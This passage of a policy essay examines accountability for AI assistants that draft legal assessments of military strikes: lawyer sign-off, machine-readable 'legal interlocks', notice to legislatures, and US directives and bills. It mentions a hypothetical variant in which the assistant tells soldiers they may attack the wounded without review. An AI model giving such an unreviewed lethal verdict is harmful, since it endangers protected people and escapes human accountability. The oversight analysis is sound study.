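An armed force could allow the assistant to find rules and draft assessments, but require a lawyer to review any verdict before it goes to anyone else. That would rule out the exchange in Variant D, where the assistant tells soldiers they may attack the wounded and no lawyer sees the answer. It would also mean that someone with professional duties was always answerable for the advice.

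The limit could apply only to answers that permit an attack. In Variant C, the assistant correctly answers that the troops may not fire on the wounded, and there is no good reason to delay that answer until a lawyer is free. Software that could warn against an attack but never approve one would still do some harm. A wrong "no" could cost the lives of soldiers under fire, and some users would read the absence of a warning as approval. But a soldier who hesitates can still ask someone, whereas there may be nobody to correct a mistaken "yes".

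Such limits are easy to evade. A soldier can put the same question to a general chatbot, and a lawyer who signs everything can make unexamined verdicts count as reviewed. The bans in the Senate bills don't prevent this either. They cover nuclear launches, surveillance and targeting of people in the United States, and lethal force without human judgment. *Just Security* points out that most decision-support software used to develop targets falls outside these bans.

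Suppliers are losing some of their power to limit how their models are used. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could still bar its soldiers from taking legal verdicts from a chatbot.

### Legal rules built into the system

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which the operator registers each AI system under a responsible legal person (in the military case, the defence organisation) and ties the system to machine-readable orders. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule stating the condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A "legal interlock" checks each act against these clauses before the system carries it out, and can allow it, deny it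 or refer it to a named officer. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone keeps following its clauses after losing contact and sends back its records when the link returns.

In the clinic case, a clause could block approval of an attack on any medical site until someone had entered the time of the warning and its deadline. That would probably have stopped the strike in Variant A, because it doesn't depend on a tired reader noticing what is missing. The clause is little more than a compulsory checklist, which an armed force could introduce without AI.

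Proportionality is much harder to build into software. Software can check whether anyone has recorded a warning, but no fixed rule can settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A faulty clause would also repeat its error in every attack it governed. If the officer who wrote the clause on hospitals copied the 2018 American legal appendix, the clause would leave out the warning, as the appendix did.

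The design also checks where intelligence came from and whether anyone has altered it. The record in Variant B could pass both checks because it might be genuine but old, so a clause would have to set a maximum age for intelligence.

The architecture records which officer approved a mission plan, so the officer could be held responsible for a bad clause in it, perhaps months later and for a strike they never saw. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

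### Reporting to legislatures

All of these measures could leave an armed force judging its own conduct. Malik and colleagues want governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would confirm that officials had established who deployed the system and who commanded it, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could then question the reviewers in closed session, on the theory that a false account is harder to sustain under follow-up questions than in a written summary.

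The proposal would need changes for legal software. At 340 strikes a day, a committee notified of each one would receive about 1,000 notices in three days. It could more easily use a notice sent when an armed force adopts or substantially changes a legal tool, especially with regular figures on how many assessments each lawyer signs and how many they reject. American law already requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, but that category is built around killing or capturing particular people and doesn't cover the introduction of a new legal tool.

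Secrecy laws are the main obstacle because they keep most oversight bodies from seeing current operations. Malik and colleagues recommend something closer to Canada's rule, under which a minister may block the review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. They concede that a government could avoid giving the notice they propose by never making the internal finding that triggers it, so they would tie the notice requirement to the authorisation instead.

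Legislators may not want to do this oversight. Malik and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz that legislators would rather respond to complaints than search for problems. But patients in a bombed clinic abroad would find it hard to complain to a committee in Washington.

### What the current and proposed rules cover

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to an AI assistant that writes legal assessments.

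On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as a way to speed up AI adoption while keeping clear lines of accountability. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn about the risks of a rapid revision and ask what would protect troops if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. *Law at the Speed of AI* found no public evidence of a new version by November.

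Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's defence bill would extend the directive beyond weapons to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Section 1524 of the bill applies to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The assistant in the clinic case fits this description, and the new policy would have to set requirements for human responsibility, testing and audits.

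None of the American texts in the table contains a provision on AI legal advice, as far as *Just Security*'s comparison shows. Some come closer than others:

| Text | Position | Closest it comes to AI legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version; update ordered | Human judgment over weapon systems |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Senate bill | Operators must assess whether AI outputs comply with the law |
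| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Its three bans are in the Senate defence bill, without its waiver | None |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Source of section 1647 of the Senate defence bill | Section 1647 requires legal review of AI used in targeting |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Senate bill | Further human review of uncertain outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Its central phrase is in section 1647 | Records of targeting decisions |
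| Section 1524 | House defence bill | Covers AI that influences decisions to use force |

Another bill, from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and performance of its people, possibly including lawyers.

Section 1653 of the Senate defence bill calls for regulations that keep the use of force under a "clear, accountable human chain of command", but *Just Security*'s account of the bill does not mention HALO's designated commander. This requirement is weaker than HALO's because a chain of command has many members and the Pentagon already says that responsibility lies there.

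Congress has not yet settled which provisions will reach the final defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. The House had passed its version by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). The two chambers then have to agree on a single text, which usually goes to a vote in December or January. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, describes the act as "almost done".

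The international texts are more general. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative, calls for legal reviews, auditable documentation and training against automation bias. It also calls on states to consider using AI to implement the law of war better, which is roughly the closest it comes to addressing AI legal advice. Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirmed in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, but they were discussing weapons. States discussed military AI again at UN talks in June 2026, and the Lieber Institute is preparing a manual. Any of these efforts could address legal advice directly, as Article 82 of Additional Protocol I did in 1977.

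### Variant A under the first four measures

Suppose the colonel's armed force had adopted sign-off with reasons, full logs, testing before use, and a ban on verdicts without a lawyer. The ban would make no difference in Variant A, because the assistant gave its draft to the major. The other three would give nearly everyone a specific task:

| Person | Task | What they would answer for if they failed |
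|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Test the assistant on attacks against medical sites and report the results | Breach of contract |
| Officer accountable for the assistant | Approve its sources, sign the test results and pass on known errors | Fielding an untested tool, or hiding a fault |
| Officer who sets the workload | Sign for the number of assessments per lawyer | Making a proper review impossible |
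| Major | Explain which rules protect the clinic and why the strike meets them | Missing the warning, or copying the draft's reasons |
| Colonel | Read the reasons and the list of known errors before approving | Approving without reasons, or ignoring a known error |

The analyst reported the facts accurately and would have nothing to answer for.

Who was at fault would depend on what the log contained. If the tests had revealed the missing warning and the major and the colonel had both received the results, they would have little excuse. If nobody had tested the assistant on a case involving a hospital, the officer accountable for it would have to explain why. If the log showed that the major had asked for fewer assessments and been refused, much of the blame would move to the officer who refused. The likely penalties would still be reprimands, loss of command or, in American forces, charges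 of dereliction, because the measures don't make a failure to warn a war crime.

The assistant might also have passed all 36 hospital scenarios and then omitted the warning for the first time in the draft about this clinic. The major would still have to explain why they didn't look up Article 13. But the accountable officer could point to a standard that the armed force had set before the strike and could defend in public. A tribunal might reasonably find that this officer had done the job properly.
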